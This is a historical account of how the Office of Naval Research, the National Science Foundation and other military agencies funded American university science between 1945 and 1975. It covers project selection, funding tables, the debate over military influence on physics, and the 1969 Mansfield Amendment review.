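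The staff had little money and had to decide how to award it. The Act did not require peer review of proposals. Following private foundations and the Public Health Service, the staff chose to fund individual projects through grants with few restrictions. A researcher submitted a proposal, and an NSF programme officer sent it to outside scientists, who reviewed it by post or in a panel. The programme officer then often had to choose between proposals of similar merit. The money went to the researcher's institution and covered direct costs plus up to 15 per cent for overhead. Most early awards went to a few colleges and universities concentrated in certain parts of the country, which Kilgore had tried to prevent.

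### How much the delay mattered

By 1950, other agencies had taken over much of the work that Bush had planned for the foundation. Bush himself moved some of it in January 1946, when he transferred 23 of OSRD's medical contracts to the Army's Surgeon General and 42 to the Public Health Service. The Service's National Institute of Health built up a grant programme that Congress liked and funded generously. The 1950 Act still gave the foundation a medical division, but Waterman never activated it because the institute already supported so much medical research.

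Truman signed both the Atomic Energy Act and the law creating ONR on 1 August 1946, less than two weeks after the compromise science bill died in the House. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime atomic facilities in January 1947 and became a leading patron of physics. The foundation could not support nuclear energy research until the Commission had agreed that the research would not harm national security. Blevins reports that in 1949–50 the Commission and the Department of Defense together accounted for 90 per cent of the $1 billion federal research and development budget.

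An earlier Act would probably not have produced the single patron that Bush wanted. The Army had told Congress in 1945 that an independent agency might weaken the Army's authority over weapons, and Navy officers were already planning ONR to work alongside a future science foundation. Guarding atomic secrets was a reason for a separate commission whether or not a foundation existed. Truman pointed out in his veto message that the 1947 bill provided no new money, only possible transfers from other agencies. Those agencies would have had to agree to give up their own funds. The deadlock did deprive the foundation of several years in which it could have built up staff and support in Congress. It then had to ask for its first real budget during the Korean War, when Congress was reluctant to spend much on general science.

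When Truman refused in June 1945 to let the Academy run military research, Bush advised him to temporarily leave the work to the armed services. Civilian scientists would only plan and advise.

Piore thought several agencies should keep funding basic research. He argued that a single patron might become narrow and restrictive, and that an agency that develops equipment must stay close to new research or its development work will suffer. He had an obvious interest in ONR's survival, but the danger of a monopoly is real, since a scientist rejected by the only funder has nowhere else to apply. Piore still supported creating a science foundation. ONR was turning away worthwhile projects for lack of money, and the Navy did not intend to pay for much more basic research than it already did.

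## How the Office of Naval Research funded universities, 1945–1950

While Congress was deadlocked over a science foundation, the Navy was already paying for university research in almost every physical science. By late 1948, its Office of Naval Research (ONR) supported basic research at about 150 colleges and nonprofit institutions in 36 states, Alaska and the District of Columbia. The money came from a military budget, but most of the scientists it funded worked on problems they had proposed themselves, and they could publish their findings.

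### The Bird Dogs' plan

In July 1941 the Secretary of the Navy set up a small office to coordinate naval research with the work of civilian scientists. Its first head, the aeronautical engineer Jerome Hunsaker, recruited four young reserve officers, a physicist, a patent attorney, an electronics specialist and a metallurgist. Two more joined later. Hunsaker called them his "bird dogs" and sent them to the Navy's laboratories to find out what the laboratories could do. After one visit, two of them reported that an engineering station at Annapolis tested equipment and did no research. Hunsaker sent their memo up through the admirals in charge, reasoning that admirals should be able to see what two "dumb Ensigns" had seen. The Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1986) includes this account in a history of the office's origins.

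The same two officers, Bruce Old and Ralph Krause, began meeting in December 1942 at Old's house in Virginia to plan the Navy's research after the war. George Karelitz, a Columbia professor working for the Navy, joined them. The minutes of their first meeting begin with a warning that research was unlikely to survive a period of tight budgets unless somebody could prove it was essential to the Navy. They argued that the Navy had to counter foreign weapons and stay ahead of them, and that industry would not do the research because it was too busy with production in wartime and would find too little profit in the work in peacetime.

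By 1 November 1943 Old and Krause had drawn up the main elements of the future office. It would report directly to the Secretary of the Navy and have an admiral at its head, its own money from Congress, and an advisory committee of leading scientists. *The Evolution of the Office of Naval Research* (1961), by the Bird Dogs, describes the years of persuasion that followed. The Navy's bureaus, which developed its ships, guns and aircraft, ran their own research and feared that a central office would interfere with it. James Forrestal, who became Secretary in 1944, responded coldly to one version of the plan. The Bird Dogs then arranged to present it to President Roosevelt, but he died before they could.

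In May 1945 Forrestal merged their office into a new Office of Research and Inventions under Admiral Harold Bowen. They expected Bowen to shelve their plan, but he adopted it. They had a bill ready by September, and Congress passed it almost word for word. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

Supporters wanted a law because the existing office rested only on an order from the Secretary of the Navy. They also wanted a budget for basic research that the Navy's bureaus could not divert to development. The law required ONR to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" for naval power and national security, and allowed it to do so by contract. A naval officer ran the office and answered to the Secretary, and up to fifteen outside scientists could give only advice. This was close to the chain of command that Truman found missing from the science foundation bill a year later.

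### Conrad's contract

ONR also needed universities willing to take its money. After four years of war, many scientists wanted to forget the Navy and go back to their old subjects. Captain Robert Conrad, a naval architect who headed planning in Bowen's office, toured the leading universities from late 1945 to win them over. He and the Navy's lawyers worked out a contract the universities could accept. Harvard, Chicago, the University of California, Caltech and MIT soon agreed to take on Navy work.

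Each university signed one general agreement with the Office of Naval Research that set out the legal terms. For each piece of research they agreed on, the two sides attached a task order describing it. They could add orders for other professors and subjects without renegotiating the terms. The research could be basic, unclassified and open to publication.

A blank copy of the eleven-page contract form survives. In it, the university promises to "use its best efforts" to carry out the work. Under this wording, a physicist who looked for an effect and did not find it could still have fulfilled the contract, unlike a supplier who failed to deliver a pump. The university had to report progress when asked, though never more than once a month, and naval representatives could inspect the work at reasonable times. A zealous officer could have used those clauses to interfere, so the scientist's freedom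 depended partly on who managed the contract.

OSRD's wartime contracts had also let scientists choose their methods, but normally to solve a military problem. Under Conrad's contract, scientists could choose the problem too. One of the first such contracts went to Charles Lauritsen at Caltech for research on light atomic nuclei. The Navy supported this work for 25 years, and it helped to explain how the sun produces its energy.

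In the fiscal year that ended in June 1946, a month before Congress enacted the law, Conrad placed 81 contracts covering 177 projects. They were worth $9.75 million in all, or about $55,000 per project. The Office of Naval Research history also reports that the new office received $40 million of unspent weapons money from the Secretary. Conrad expected the programme to cost about $25 million a year, so that money alone would have covered about nineteen months.

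### How ONR chose projects

In speeches to universities Conrad said that nobody could direct research from outside, because it "must follow only its inner promptings". ONR's procedure was less free than that. Alan Waterman, its chief scientist, described it to the advisory committee in October 1946, and Piore described a more developed version two years later. Together they give roughly this sequence:

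1. The staff looked at what the Navy was trying to develop and worked out which fields of science bore on it.
2. They identified the best people in those fields and asked each of them what research most needed doing, and what they would do themselves with suitable facilities and staff.
3. If the answer matched something the Navy wanted to encourage, the scientist wrote a proposal and sent it through the department and the university administration.
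4. The head of the relevant ONR branch, a civilian scientist with research experience in the field, consulted other specialists and made a recommendation.
5. An executive committee considered the recommendation and passed its own to the Chief of Naval Research, who could then approve a contract.

Waterman warned against showing a scientist a list of the Navy's problems and asking which one appealed. He said the scientist, not the staff, was the authority on the subject. By the time he spoke, researchers had begun to approach ONR without an invitation.

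The Navy chose which fields to fund but let scientists choose their own problems within them. From the Navy's point of view, much of the programme was use-inspired basic research, even when the professor was simply curious. Restricting the fields may not have hurt much, because the Navy's interests were so broad. A physicist, a chemist or an oceanographer could usually find a branch to apply to, though a historian could not.

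Piore lists five considerations in selecting a project: its scientific merit, the investigators' ability, the training it would give young scientists, the institution's background in the subject and its administration's support, and the possible effect on the Navy's present and future needs. The branches had different ways of judging the first four. Piore does not say who judged the Navy's needs, but ONR's own staff presumably did, since a committee of astronomers would have known little about them.

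ONR deliberately tried three methods of judging the science in proposals at the same time. In earth science, astronomy and pure mathematics, committees of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed every proposal. In electronics, where the Navy had its own experts, ONR sent proposals to scientists in naval bureaus and laboratories. The chemistry and nuclear physics branches used committees that ONR had set up with members from outside the Navy. Piore explained that federal support for basic research was new and nobody yet knew the best way to choose which research to support.

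The experiment was sensible, but it was a poor test of the three review methods because each was used in different fields. A difference in results might have come from the field rather than the reviewers. Piore thought all three methods produced sound judgements, but he offered no comparison of what the chosen projects achieved.

Decades later he remembered the early days differently, telling ONR's historian that there was "no peer review or anything like that" because one or two phone calls were enough to learn what the scientific community thought of somebody. The two accounts may describe different years, since a few dozen projects need less procedure than 500. They also suggest that ONR relied heavily on reputation. Its staff had good evidence about the many applicants they had seen at work during the war, but this didn't help young scientists whom nobody in Washington had met.

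The staff had considerable discretion. Piore recalled using the electronics budget to develop powerful radio tubes at Stanford for a physics project, a planned particle accelerator. In his 1948 article he wrote that advisory committees were valuable, but that the operation's success depended on the calibre of the scientists running it.

To keep those scientists in touch with research, ONR borrowed some of them from universities for one or two years. In late 1948 three of the eight branch heads in Piore's division were on leave from their universities, and Piore was spending a year at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, which the armed services paid for. People who moved back and forth knew the field well, but they also had colleagues, and sometimes future employers, among the applicants. The advisory committee had a similar problem, since Karl Compton was still president of MIT when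 he joined it. Truman had objected to such conflicts in the science foundation bill, though that bill would have given the power to the scientists themselves.

### What the money bought

In 1948, Piore's Physical Sciences Division spread its $20 million a year over about 500 research tasks, which involved some 1,800 senior investigators and 2,000 graduate students. The dollar amounts below are his percentages for fiscal year 1947–48 multiplied by that annual rate.

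| Branch | Share | Approximate amount ($ million a year) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nuclear physics | 30% | 6.0 |
| Physics | 15% | 3.0 |
| Mechanics and materials | 12% | 2.4 |
| Electronics | 11% | 2.2 |
| Geophysics | 9% | 1.8 |
| Mathematics | 8% | 1.6 |
| Chemistry | 8% | 1.6 |
| Fluid mechanics | 7% | 1.4 |
| Total | 100% | 20.0 |

The $20 million divided among about 500 tasks comes to $40,000 each. Piore put the average at around $20,000 outside nuclear physics, which needed large machines and teams and so cost more. These figures fit only roughly, because the other seven branches had 70 per cent of the money, or $14 million. That was enough for 700 tasks at $20,000 each, but the whole division had only about 500, including those in nuclear physics. Perhaps by "average" Piore meant a typical task, and a few expensive projects outside nuclear physics made up the difference.

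He also reported that about half the tasks received less than $15,000 each. Those 250 tasks received at most $3.75 million in total, which left at least $16.25 million for the other half, an average of at least $65,000 each. Most of the money went to large projects, even though many of the scientists who dealt with ONR had small ones.

Consumer prices are now about 14 times as high as in 1948, so a typical task, at $20,000 a year, would cost about $280,000 a year today. Conrad had estimated that one scientist, with assistants and overhead, would cost $20,000 a year, but Piore's division had between three and four senior investigators per task. Presumably most of them worked on their task part-time and drew much of their pay from the university.

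ONR received about three times as many worthwhile proposals as it could support. If it chose only among these, it funded roughly one in three. The odds that a scientist with an idea would get funding are harder to know, because the staff talked with scientists before they applied and must have discouraged some of them.

At first, most of the money went to the large universities, which had planned for research as soon as the war allowed. Smaller colleges came in later because they were overwhelmed by returning soldiers. By 1948 they had about 40 per cent of the projects, and Piore considered this balance appropriate. He did not give their share of the money, which would be a better measure of whether ONR had spread its support as Senator Kilgore wanted a science foundation to do.

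Only three of the 500 university projects were classified. Piore attributed secrecy in basic research to ignorance, fear and a lack of confidence, and encouraged scientists to publish in the usual journals. Openness also helped ONR avoid paying twice for the same work. ONR held conferences on subjects such as polymers and very low temperatures, where nearly all its investigators in the field could hear about each other's work.

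The figure of three would not include secret work that moved off campus. When a project produced something that the Navy or the investigator thought should be secret, they consulted the university. The secret part could stay there under security rules or move to a naval or commercial laboratory. The low number is good evidence that professors could usually publish, but weaker evidence about how much of their work led to secret research elsewhere.

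### Mathematics and computing

The mathematician Mina Rees had spent the war as an assistant to the head of OSRD's mathematics panel. In June 1946 ONR invited her to set up its programme in the mathematical sciences. She doubted that her colleagues would want military support in peacetime. Some might also have asked why the military should pay, since a mathematician then needed little more than an office. The Navy gave her no guidelines except the law. In *The computing program of the Office of Naval Research, 1946-1953*, Rees recalls travelling widely to ask senior mathematicians what kind of programme would be suitable and whether they would take part.

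After these consultations Rees and her staff decided to support pure and applied mathematics, statistics and the development of computers. They also supported numerical analysis, the study of how to get reliable answers from long calculations that are approximate at each step. Electronic computers were still being built, and Rees wanted people to know how to use them well by the time they arrived. A funder with a narrower view of its job might have bought the computers without supporting the mathematics.

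The staff's second task was to watch anywhere for mathematical results that could help the Navy. One soon came from George Dantzig, then working for the Air Force, who developed linear programming, a way of finding the best plan when the costs and limits are all simple sums.

A small shipping problem shows the idea. Suppose depot A holds 60 tons of supplies and depot B holds 40, and two ports need 50 tons each. Shipping a ton from A costs $2 to the first port and $4 to the second, while from B it costs $3 to either. Let *x* be the number of tons that go from A to the first port. The other three shipments follow from it: 60 − *x* from A to the second port, 50 − *x* from B to the first and *x* − 10 from B to the second. None of these can be negative, so *x* must lie between 10 and 50. The total cost is

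2*x* + 4(60 − *x*) + 3(50 − *x*) + 3(*x* − 10) = 360 − 2*x*.

The cheapest plan makes *x* as large as possible. The bill is $260 at 50 tons and $340 at 10 tons. The best answer lies at the edge of what is allowed, and this holds for larger problems too. Dantzig's method moves along the edges of the permitted region from one corner to a better one until no neighbouring corner is an improvement. A navy has thousands of items and destinations, so it needs such a method and a computer to run it.

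Dantzig's work led to a substantial logistics programme at ONR. The episode supports employing able scientists in a mission agency, because someone on the staff had to understand the new mathematics and see its uses. It less clearly supports funding mathematics in universities, since ONR had not paid for this result. But the two policies are hard to separate in practice, because Rees's staff knew the field partly through funding it, and good mathematicians would have had less reason to join an office with no money to spend.

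### Piore's case for several patrons

Piore drew on ONR's own practice when he warned against having a single patron for basic research. The office was careful to leave some of the Navy's basic research to others within the Navy.

Having several patrons makes it less likely that one group's prejudice will shut out a whole subject, though it does not fund more projects if the total budget is fixed. This works only if the patrons judge separately, and in the late 1940s they did not always do so. The Atomic Energy Commission distributed some of its basic-research money through ONR, and Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, sat on the advisory committees of both. A scientist whom this circle disliked could have applied to both agencies and faced the same opinion at both. Piore's argument is sound, but it requires agencies with different reviewers and different purposes.

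Piore also wanted agencies with development programmes to stay close to research. A branch head who talks to investigators every week hears about results before they are in print and about failures that are never published. Naval engineers could have read ONR's public results no matter who had paid for the research, but reading is a slow way to learn what is happening in a field, and engineers may not know what to look for.

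The Bird Dogs had seen what could happen without such contact. Early in the war they asked a senior submarine officer to support research on protecting submarines, since the enemy was probably working on weapons such as homing torpedoes. He refused because American submarines were doing well in the Pacific. The Bird Dogs say the Navy suffered badly for this kind of thinking. The episode suggests that somebody inside the Navy had to keep raising the subject. It does not prove that bringing research into the Navy would make officers listen, since this officer ignored a research need in his own service.

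Piore claimed ONR had shown that federal support was possible without limiting scientists' freedom, provided the agency was "concerned only with research" and had no operational responsibilities. He also argued that agencies which develop equipment should fund research, and he reconciled the two claims by distinguishing between offices within the Navy. The bureaus mainly developed equipment and ONR was mainly responsible for research, much as large companies kept their laboratories apart from their development units.

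Piore's argument directly answers Vannevar Bush. Piore accepted that development can push research out of the way, but he thought a separate office was enough protection and a separate agency unnecessary. ONR's first years support him, but they were easy years. The office had leftover war money, its staff knew the scientists personally, and the Navy had not yet had to choose between research and ships. Although a separate office could protect a professor from the Bureau of Ordnance, the Secretary and Congress still decided how much money ONR had. By the late 1940s, some naval officers were asking why a shrinking research budget should pay for academic science.

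### Foresight or accident

The Bird Dogs, who helped build ONR, attribute the Navy's readiness to act when OSRD closed to "far-sighted planning", and report that many experts gave ONR much of the credit for American leadership in basic research. In *Science and the Navy*, a history based on interviews and archives, Harvey Sapolsky (1990) agrees that ONR served as a "surrogate national science foundation" from 1946 to 1950. But he argues that it took on that role largely through a "bureaucratic accident", not because the Navy was especially enlightened.

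ONR's focus on university science was partly an accident, because Admiral Bowen had wanted it to develop nuclear propulsion. In 1939, when he was responsible for the Naval Research Laboratory, he had found $1,500 for a physicist there who wanted to study nuclear power for submarines, according to the Naval Submarine League. After the war he hoped ONR would take on nuclear propulsion, but the Bureau of Ships won the job. Zuoyue Wang writes in Rothenberg's *The History of Science in the United States* (2001) that this defeat allowed the Bird Dogs' vision of cooperation with university scientists to dominate. If Bowen had won, ONR might have become mainly an engineering organisation with a secondary university programme.

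The Bird Dogs' own documents partly support Sapolsky. In their 1942 meetings they discussed giving the Navy its own research organisation and did not discuss supporting the nation's universities. By September 1944 their plan did emphasise basic research, but they expected Congress to create another agency for the Navy's office to work with. They did not plan for that agency to be missing for four years. They admit as much when they write that the effect of their victory went far beyond what they had expected.

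Luck was only part of the explanation, though. Conrad had placed 177 projects by June 1946, while Bowen was still in charge and before the law passed. He had spent months persuading universities that were reluctant to deal with the Navy, and his contract was deliberately designed. ONR was lucky to have spare money and no competitors, but the Bird Dogs and Conrad had prepared an office that could take advantage of both. The Army also had money but did not build anything comparable at the time.

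Nobody in authority clearly decided that the Navy should support science in general. Piore remembered the staff as missionaries, confident to the point of arrogance, trying to get the best scientists back to research. "No one ever told us to stop doing it," he said. Wang notes that ONR covered so many fields that it was in effect an "Office of National Research". Without a clear decision behind it, this breadth depended on the judgement of a few officials and the tolerance of their superiors, and had very little legal protection.

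In 1951 Waterman left ONR to become the first director of the National Science Foundation. He had taught physics at Yale before joining OSRD in 1942, and TIME gave him much of the credit for the "extraordinary respect" that scientists outside the government felt for ONR. The Navy has since described ONR's procedures as the model for the foundation's. The two agencies were most alike in how staff scientists and outside specialists chose projects. The foundation paid by grant instead of by Conrad's contract, and it did not have to consider whether a proposal would be useful to the Navy.

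## Military funding of university science and its limits, 1950–1975

The Korean War began less than seven weeks after Truman signed the National Science Foundation Act. Congress soon gave the armed services far more money for research, but gave the new foundation very little. For the next twenty years the military paid for much of American physics and engineering through ONR and several newer offices. Historians disagree about whether military funding changed the science. Congress allowed NSF to fund applied research in 1968, and restricted what the military could support in 1969.

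### How large the military share was

Kevles writes in *Cold war and hot physics* that the Korean War permanently raised federal spending on research and development, which had been about $1 billion a year in the late 1940s. By 1955 it had reached $2.5 billion, 85 per cent of it for defence, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant*. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket powerful enough to carry a hydrogen bomb between continents. Spending on defence research nearly doubled, from $3.3 billion in fiscal 1957 to $6.1 billion in 1960.

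Most of that money went on developing missiles, aircraft and other equipment, much of it in industry. Universities received far less, but their federal income grew almost as fast. *R&D expenditures at universities and colleges, by source of funds* lists $138 million of federal money in 1953, $229 million in 1957 and $405 million in 1960. The federal government paid for 54 per cent of university research in 1953 and 63 per cent in 1960. Its share peaked at 73 per cent in the late 1960s, according to *R&D at Colleges and Universities*.

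The clearest figures on who funded university research around 1950 are for physics. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) reports the historian Paul Forman's finding that defence agencies provided 96 per cent of the funds for basic physics research in universities in 1949. Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a defence agency because it was responsible for nuclear weapons. By 1954 the share had risen to 98 per cent, even though NSF had opened by then. NSF was too small to have much effect. Its first full budget, $3.5 million, equalled about 2.5 per cent of the federal money that universities spent on research the following year.

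Physics was unusually close to the military, and university science as a whole soon had weaker military ties. The government's breakdown of research funding by agency begins in 1963.

| Source of federal money | 1963 ($ million) | Share | 1970 ($ million) | Share | 1975 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Department of Defense | 218 | 16% | 216 | 15% | 203 | 8% |
| AEC or its successor | 76 | 6% | 100 | 7% | 132 | 5% |
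| NSF | 256 | 19% | 228 | 15% | 435 | 18% |
| Health agencies | 581 | 44% | 518 | 35% | 1,077 | 45% |
| All agencies | 1,329 | 100% | 1,476 | 100% | 2,411 | 100% |

The 1963 column comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for science and engineering to universities and colleges* and includes fellowships, buildings and other support for science. The later columns, from Science and Engineering Indicators' *Federal obligations for academic R&D, by agency* (2008), cover research and development only. NSF spent heavily on education, so the 1963 figure overstates its share of research.

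Even so, by the early 1960s the Department of Defense was no longer the main funder of university science. The health agencies gave more than twice as much. After Sputnik, Congress also more than tripled NSF's appropriation, from $40 million in fiscal 1958 to $134 million in 1959, and by 1968 it was nearly $500 million. The argument about military influence is therefore mostly about physics and engineering, where the armed services remained important for longer.

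### The other military patrons

The Army and the Air Force eventually built their own research offices. The General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, described them in its report *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research*. The Army Research Office had a branch in Durham, North Carolina, that gave universities contracts and grants in mathematics and the physical, engineering and environmental sciences. The Air Force had an Office of Aerospace Research. In early 1970 the Navy was running about 2,500 basic research projects, the Air Force 1,900 and the Army 1,600, some in universities and others in industry or the services' own laboratories.

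In 1958, after Sputnik, the Department of Defense created another research funder, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). ARPA began with space projects but soon lost most of them to NASA, the new civilian space agency, and turned to more general research. Hashimoto (1998), in *Science after 1940*, writes that ARPA gave a few promising young academics, mostly at elite universities, grants about ten times the size of NSF's.

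Scientists liked military patrons partly because they gave large grants. Lee DuBridge of Caltech wanted ONR to continue its support because he thought NSF "wholly unsuitable for the support of large research projects at large research centers". Scientists also liked having somewhere else to apply, which Emanuel Piore had given as a reason for several agencies to fund basic research.

An accelerator at Stanford showed the limits of this advantage. Zuoyue Wang describes in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* how Stanford physicists proposed a two-mile machine in April 1957 and sent the proposal to the Department of Defense, the AEC and NSF. Construction would cost $78 million, almost twice NSF's appropriation for the following year. The physicists privately preferred ONR, which had paid for their four earlier machines and interfered less than the AEC. President Eisenhower's science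 advisers suggested that the three agencies share the cost, and in March 1958 the Pentagon approved $3 million and asked the other two to match it. The AEC, which already dominated the field, refused and offered to pay for the whole machine, as it eventually did. With a machine this expensive, the richest agency could block an arrangement it disliked, whereas a chemist with a $20,000 project could try a second agency if the first said no.

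### Did military money change the questions?

In 1987 Forman argued that military patronage had changed the direction of American physics. He noted that funding for basic physics research had grown 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War, and that after the war nearly all of it came from defence agencies. According to Hashimoto, Forman cited a comparison of atomic physics in the United States and Europe that found American work more pragmatic and more concerned with instruments. Forman attributed the difference to the Americans' involvement in weapons projects. He called physicists' belief that they were choosing their own problems "the illusion of autonomy".

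Forman could be right even if no officer ever told a professor what to study. Suppose a military office pays for microwave equipment because the services need better radar. Students learn to use the equipment, and when they become professors they choose problems they can solve with it. Each chooses freely, but the field as a whole studies different problems than it would have without the military's money.

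Forman's subject was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser and its microwave forerunner, the maser. In 1958 ONR asked the physicist Charles Townes, a leader in maser research, to organise a conference on technological uses of the effects involved. The organisers called the subject "quantum electronics", a name that placed it between physics and engineering. Physics Today's *Cold war science* gives a later example from the historian Benjamin Wilson, who argues that hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics. Its founders moved easily between secret work for defence contractors and open research at elite universities.

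Kevles replied in 1990 that Forman seemed to assume a "true" physics from which the military had diverted people. Some subjects, such as particle physics, are driven by questions within the science, while others have always depended on practical interests, as fluid mechanics has on ships and aircraft. Kevles accepted that defence agencies were the main patrons and that physics had become part of the national security system. In his view this made physics more diverse, and most physicists welcomed it. They also advised the government on weapons, which does not suggest that they felt used.

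The Stanford accelerator supports Kevles's argument, because the proposal justified it almost entirely by its value to particle physics. The AEC's reasons were less purely scientific. It had to defend such spending to Congress and did so by citing competition with the Soviet Union. In 1956 it decided to build a large accelerator near Chicago to keep the United States ahead in accelerator energy. A funder with that aim will favour the biggest machines, even if smaller experiments would teach physicists more for the money. So particle physicists may have chosen their own questions, but they still owed their large share of the budget to the Cold War.

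Forman and Kevles were partly answering different questions. One is whether military money changed the mix of research, and the other is whether the new mix was worse. Kevles is convincing on the second, because "distortion" implies that there was a correct mix, and neither man can say what it would have been. His answer to the first is weaker, because a historian can show that physicists with different patrons studied different things without knowing what they should have studied.

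Forman's comparison with Europe tries to do that, but it is not a clean test. European laboratories were poor after the war and lacked the equipment that American laboratories inherited from radar work. American physicists may also have been more practical than Europeans before the military paid them anything. Three kinds of evidence would help:

- **Topics before and after 1940.** If American and European physicists already differed in the 1930s, only the growth in the difference could be due to the war and what followed it.
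- **Projects that ONR narrowly refused.** If the worthwhile proposals that ONR turned away were on different subjects, and their authors then dropped them, ONR's preferences affected what got done.
- **Scientists who changed patrons.** If physicists kept the same questions after moving from the Air Force to NSF, the source of their money probably mattered little. Congress created many such cases in 1970, although Hashimoto wrote almost thirty years later that historians still had to analyse the effects on university research.

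Even with good evidence of this kind, somebody would still have to judge what the missing research was worth.

Stuart Leslie studied MIT and Stanford and found weapons-related subjects in their engineering departments and even in textbooks, such as John Slater's *Microwave Electronics*. MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, which had grown out of wartime radar research, received $600,000 a year from the Office of Naval Research and the Army. Leslie thought the real harm of military patronage was the lost opportunity to do things differently, though he admitted that nobody can know exactly what the alternative would have been.

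The education historian Roger Geiger objected that MIT and Stanford were not typical. He also distinguished between military money for contract research centres, for particular technologies, and for the general development of universities. The last came with fewer demands. Between 1967 and 1971, for example, the Pentagon's Project THEMIS spread $94 million over 82 institutions. Geiger thought that a lack of military money would have caused a greater distortion than the money did, because universities would have done much less research.

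That depends on what Congress would have done instead. Geiger is probably right about the early 1950s, because a Congress that gave NSF so little was unlikely to give a civilian agency the military's money. His argument is weaker for the years after Sputnik, because Congress was then willing to triple NSF's budget in a year.

### NSF's new powers and the campus protests

NSF's first two directors, Alan Waterman and Leland Haworth, resisted pressure to support much applied research. In 1965 a House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario of Connecticut began a long review of the foundation. Ramzanali writes that the subcommittee found NSF unresponsive to the country's "swelling, fast-changing contemporary problems", including pollution, housing and transport.

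The result was the Daddario–Kennedy amendment of 1968, which Edward Kennedy sponsored in the Senate. It allowed NSF to fund applied research and explicitly listed the social sciences, which NSF had previously had to support under "other sciences". The president would now appoint the deputy director and four assistant directors as well as the director. Congress also replaced NSF's permanent authorisation with one that had to be renewed every year.

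Harley Kilgore had wanted much of this in the 1940s. According to Ramzanali, Congress ended NSF's permanent authorisation because it believed that applied research needed closer oversight. This partly confirmed Vannevar Bush's worry about mixing practical and basic research in one agency. The new power came with little money at first. NSF's first programme under it, on problems such as urban growth and the environment, had $6 million in fiscal 1970 and still relied on researchers to send in proposals.

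By then the Vietnam War had turned many students and some professors against military research. In March 1969 scientists and students at MIT stopped work for a day to protest the military use of science, and the next month Stanford students occupied a laboratory that did secret electronics research. Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute, a large military contractor, in 1970. MIT gave up its missile-guidance laboratory in 1973.

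The protests also showed that universities depended on more of the government than the Pentagon. In 1972, Ramzanali reports, President Richard Nixon told his budget office to cut federal funding to MIT drastically because the university did not support his views on the war. Politics affected NSF too. According to Mazuzan, Nixon's administration dropped its first choice for NSF director in 1969, the Cornell scientist Franklin Long, because he opposed its missile-defence programme.

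### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought civilian agencies should pay for civilian science. Some Pentagon officials doubted that basic research was worth the money, and an internal study, Project Hindsight, had supported their view. Section 203 of the military procurement act for fiscal 1970, known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Department of Defense from using the act's funds for any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

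In December 1969 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered a review of every active project, including a written statement of each one's military purpose. Nobody told the reviewers how directly a project had to relate to a military purpose. One senior official told GAO that there should be no specific criteria because it was a matter of individual judgement.

| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Share |
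|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| ARPA | about 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | about 6,600 | 434 | 6.5% |

Reviewers usually disqualified a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject, or because the research was too far from any application. After fourteen years, the Navy stopped supporting research on preventing tooth decay through diet because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. It also dropped a study of radio stars that had cost $4.6 million over fifteen years. The Air Force gave up a study of whistling swans that it had hoped would reduce collisions between the birds and aircraft. The Army ended its sixteen-year support for a mathematician's work on Riemann surfaces. Five Army laboratories had endorsed the work but said it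 had no direct application to their needs.

The decisions depended heavily on who was reviewing. Of 200 Navy projects in general physics, the first two levels of reviewers rejected 5, but the Chief of Naval Research disqualified 47. In the Air Force, senior officials sometimes reversed rejections instead. A special committee rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a more senior official reinstated 73 of them because he thought the committee did not know enough astronomy to see their uses. Officials admitted to GAO that almost any project could look relevant with the right wording.

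The review had little financial effect. The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million of the $379 million available for basic research that year. Three-quarters of that $8.8 million was for in-house work or projects that had already been funded, so the services cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending.

One year's figures understate the effect because the services usually funded projects for about a year at a time, and without the law many would have continued for years. The losses fell heavily on a few subjects. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, and the Navy decided to end its programmes in fundamental and elementary particle physics. The review's figures could not include the proposals that scientists stopped sending, or that programme managers discouraged, because they expected trouble over relevance.

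In October 1970 Congress softened the rule, requiring only that research have a potential relationship to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. But by then the services and ARPA had made written statements of military relevance part of their procedures. A programme manager who wanted to support a mathematician now had to be ready to justify the decision to a non-mathematician.

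### How much NSF took over

The Nixon administration expected NSF to take over some of the research the military had funded. Its budget office offered NSF an extra $100 million if the foundation started a large programme of applied research on national problems. About half of the increase was for that programme, and the rest, about $50 million, was to help NSF meet its new responsibilities after the Mansfield Amendment. That was more than five times that year's funding for the projects the amendment disqualified, so officials were evidently preparing for a wider military withdrawal. In return, NSF agreed to phase out its grants for developing universities and much of its education work.

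Between 1970 and 1975, NSF's spending on university research rose from $228 million to $435 million, while the Department of Defense's fell from $216 million to $203 million. Consumer prices rose by about 39 per cent in those years. In 1970 dollars, the department's spending fell by $70 million, or nearly a third, and NSF's increase of about $86 million more than offset that decline.

The totals do not show that NSF took over the same projects. A physicist who lost an Air Force contract had to compete for an NSF grant with everybody else in the field. Part of NSF's new money also went to its applied programme, Research Applied to National Needs, which received nearly $500 million before it ended in 1978. It funded work on energy, pollution, transport and other problems that NSF had selected, instead of waiting for proposals in each discipline. Many scientists, most of NSF's staff and the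 National Science Board feared that it would take money from basic research. The directors answered that much of the programme was basic research in support of practical projects.

Hashimoto blames reduced government support for a financial crisis in universities in the 1970s. The Mansfield Amendment can explain only a small part of the crisis. Federal money for university research grew by about 18 per cent after inflation between 1970 and 1975, but the National Institutes of Health provided almost all of the growth. Total funding from other agencies stayed flat, after two decades in which departments had got used to expansion.

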